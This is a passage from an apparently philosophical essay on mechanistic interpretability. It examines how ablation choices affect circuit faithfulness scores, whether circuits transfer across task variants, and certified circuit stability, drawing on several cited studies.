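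Both claims can be true, because a network can run the clock procedure and, at a more abstract level, the shared algorithm, just as one program can implement two versions of Euclid's method. A realist about patterns can accept this, since patterns can exist at several levels at once. But then the question of which algorithm a network runs has no single answer unless we name a level. Sun and Toneva prefer the word "interpretation" because definitions of equivalence that ignore the level have pathological results.

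An approximate circuit is easier to defend when described more abstractly, because the description has fewer details that could be wrong. But a description can be too abstract to identify an algorithm. The clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a lookup table all "add modulo 113", which is only the task they perform.

### How the ablation affects the score

Researchers usually choose between rival circuits by comparing their faithfulness scores. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that these scores depend on the circuit, but also on the choice of replacement values and the decision to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They argued that the ablation even determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, if the replacement values preserve a sentence's grammar, the circuit doesn't have to work out the grammar itself.

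These effects were large in the Pythia experiments. In the largest model, the shared core was 85 percentage points more accurate when all its components' outgoing connections stayed intact than when only the selected ones did. In Pythia-410M, adding the band-specific connections to the core raised accuracy by 45 points when the replacement values came from other prompts, but by only 0.1 points when they were zeros.

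A low score may reflect the ablation method more than the circuit itself. If one of the circuit's heads depends on a steady signal from outside the circuit, replacing outside activations with zeros will disrupt that head, but replacing them with their averages won't. A rival circuit that makes more mistakes but doesn't need the signal could then score higher under zero ablation.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They started with reference circuits for fourteen tasks. Four were published circuits for pretrained language models, including the indirect-object circuit, which they represented with 963 connections. The other ten came from artificial models that other researchers had built around known computations. For each circuit, they made alternatives of the same size by replacing anywhere from a single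 component to 75% of the circuit.

Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. The held-out score gave the share of 100 other prompts on which its answer matched the full model's. (For a task about comparing years, it gave the share of acceptable answers instead.) For the held-out score, the replacement values always came from other prompts, a method called resampling. Geng and colleagues say that faithfulness "misranks" a pair if the circuit with the worse held-out score has the higher faithfulness. For pairs of altered circuits in the four language-model tasks, the results were as follows, with the average loss in held-out performance in brackets:

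| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

The held-out score always uses resampling, so when faithfulness is measured with averages or zeros, a disagreement between the two scores might mean that the ablations test different things, not that the faithfulness score is wrong. The first column is a fairer test because both scores use resampling there.

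Misranking under resampling was more common among circuits that automated methods produced. Across four such methods, ranking by faithfulness put 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order on the language-model tasks. But the average loss in these cases was only about 1 to 2 percentage points, so most of the rival circuits were nearly as good. Someone who picks the more faithful circuit will often pick the worse of two similar circuits but less often make a serious mistake.

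To test whether the replacement values caused the errors, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's real signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that put the better circuit ahead, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the errors. However, the search tried up to 50 random restorations for each pair, so it doesn't show that a typical restoration works. Geng and colleagues also caution that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit would not have computed itself.

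For an idealizer, the replacement values are one of the model's false assumptions, so a faithfulness score should be reported with the values used. An idealizer who accepts multiple models could use several ablations, but would still need a rule for cases where different circuits score best under different ablations. Dennett's tolerance doesn't cover these cases well, because both circuits serve the same aim and one serves it better on new prompts.

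The causal test of an algorithm avoids part of the problem, because the rest of the network runs as usual during a swap such as the one on the S-inhibition heads. The held-out score compares only answers, so the circuit that scores best may not be the mechanism either. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results concern behaviour, not the identity of mechanisms.

### New versions of a familiar task

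Matching a network on new prompts of the same kind is still a fairly easy test. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues compared transformers with simplified versions on tasks such as predicting balanced brackets. The simplified versions could match the originals closely on familiar data but diverge on new structures. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites this work in arguing that circuit-finding methods overfit to the examples researchers give them.

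Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. For example, they varied the number of people in an indirect-object sentence or changed active sentences to passive ones. For each version, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and evaluated it on 200 others, using the most important 5% of the model's connections. They then ran each circuit on another version's test prompts and counted a failure only if it did worse than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The 136 pairs came from GPT-2 small and two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters.

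| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions. In the box task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The indirect-object task did worst, with 3 of 21 pairs transferring both ways. This matters because the three-step procedure was meant to explain a task, not a sentence template.

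The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might only overlap. Pythia's circuits for common words also did worse on rare words than its circuits for rare words did on common ones, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not take that as a sign of a different mechanism.

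The overlap between two circuits doesn't settle whether they work on each other's inputs either. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's inputs had a median overlap of 45%. Circuits for different bands in the largest Pythia model overlapped by only 37% and still transferred fairly well. The models and methods differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to run circuits on each other's inputs before drawing conclusions from their connections.

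A circuit can also be highly faithful while combining two largely different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran a circuit discovery method on Llama-3.1-8B with an equal mix of addition problems and box problems. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the circuits found from each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of these two circuits.

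Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which connections seem to matter for each one before looking for circuits. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping largely separated the two versions without using labels. The resulting circuits specialized clearly in only four of the seven. For the other kinds of pair, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

A realist who requires patterns to be projectible has to narrow the claim when a circuit fails to transfer. For example, the pattern may hold only for questions about the first object, and another pattern may hold for the eighth. An idealizer can also restrict where the model applies, as physicists do when they limit the ideal gas law to low pressure. This is reasonable as long as researchers can state the limits before testing. If they discover the limits only when the circuit fails, and revise them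 each time, the circuit only summarizes its data. Someone who holds that circuits state algorithms can reply that the network runs several algorithms and switches between them, but that account is incomplete until it explains what determines which one runs.

### A guarantee of stability

Anani and colleagues try to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on the choice of examples. They delete a random part of the dataset, run a discovery method on the rest, and repeat 1,000 times. A component belongs to the certified circuit only if nearly all runs include it. The method also certifies the exclusion of components that nearly all runs leave out. The remaining components are undecided and also stay out of the circuit.

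The procedure comes with a guarantee. Let p be the chance that a run deletes any given example, and τ the share of runs that a component needs. The decision about the component is then safe against r changes to the dataset, where r is the largest whole number for which

p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

A change to the dataset can be an added, removed or replaced example. The usual settings for image models were p = 0.6, the probability that a run deletes any given example, and τ = 0.95, the minimum share of runs in favour of a component. If someone replaces one image, 60% of runs delete it anyway and give the same result. At most 40% of runs can change, which leaves at least 55% in favour of the component, still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs delete both, so up to 64% could change and a majority is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee therefore covers only one change at these settings,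 although larger datasets allow guarantees of up to 59 changes. Because the researchers estimate the shares from a sample of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The certified circuits were also smaller and often more accurate. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, Anani and colleagues found one circuit for each of 100 kinds of object. On ordinary images, the certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, and the standard method's circuits averaged 83% with 70%. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits did the indirect-object task perfectly with 13% of the connections, while the standard method needed 30%. When the researchers repeated the search on different kinds of images, the certified circuits usually changed less than the standard ones.

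The certified circuits' accuracy doesn't measure how well they agree with the network. On a set of difficult images, the circuits scored 94% and the full network only 7%. Each circuit contains components chosen for one kind of object, and the crocodile circuit is tested only on images of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. A circuit that correctly classifies images that the network nearly always gets wrong may capture something useful about crocodiles, but it doesn't describe how the network classifies those images.

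Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that ignored its data and always returned the same hundred neurons would be perfectly stable. A guarantee of stability still helps a realist about patterns rule out components that appear only because of the particular sample. A minimalist idealizer can use it to leave out components that reflect the choice of images rather than the object in them. Neither can treat it as proof that the remaining components carry out the steps assigned to them. To prove that, researchers would have to intervene on those components in the full network and show that the circuit also predicts the network's mistakes.
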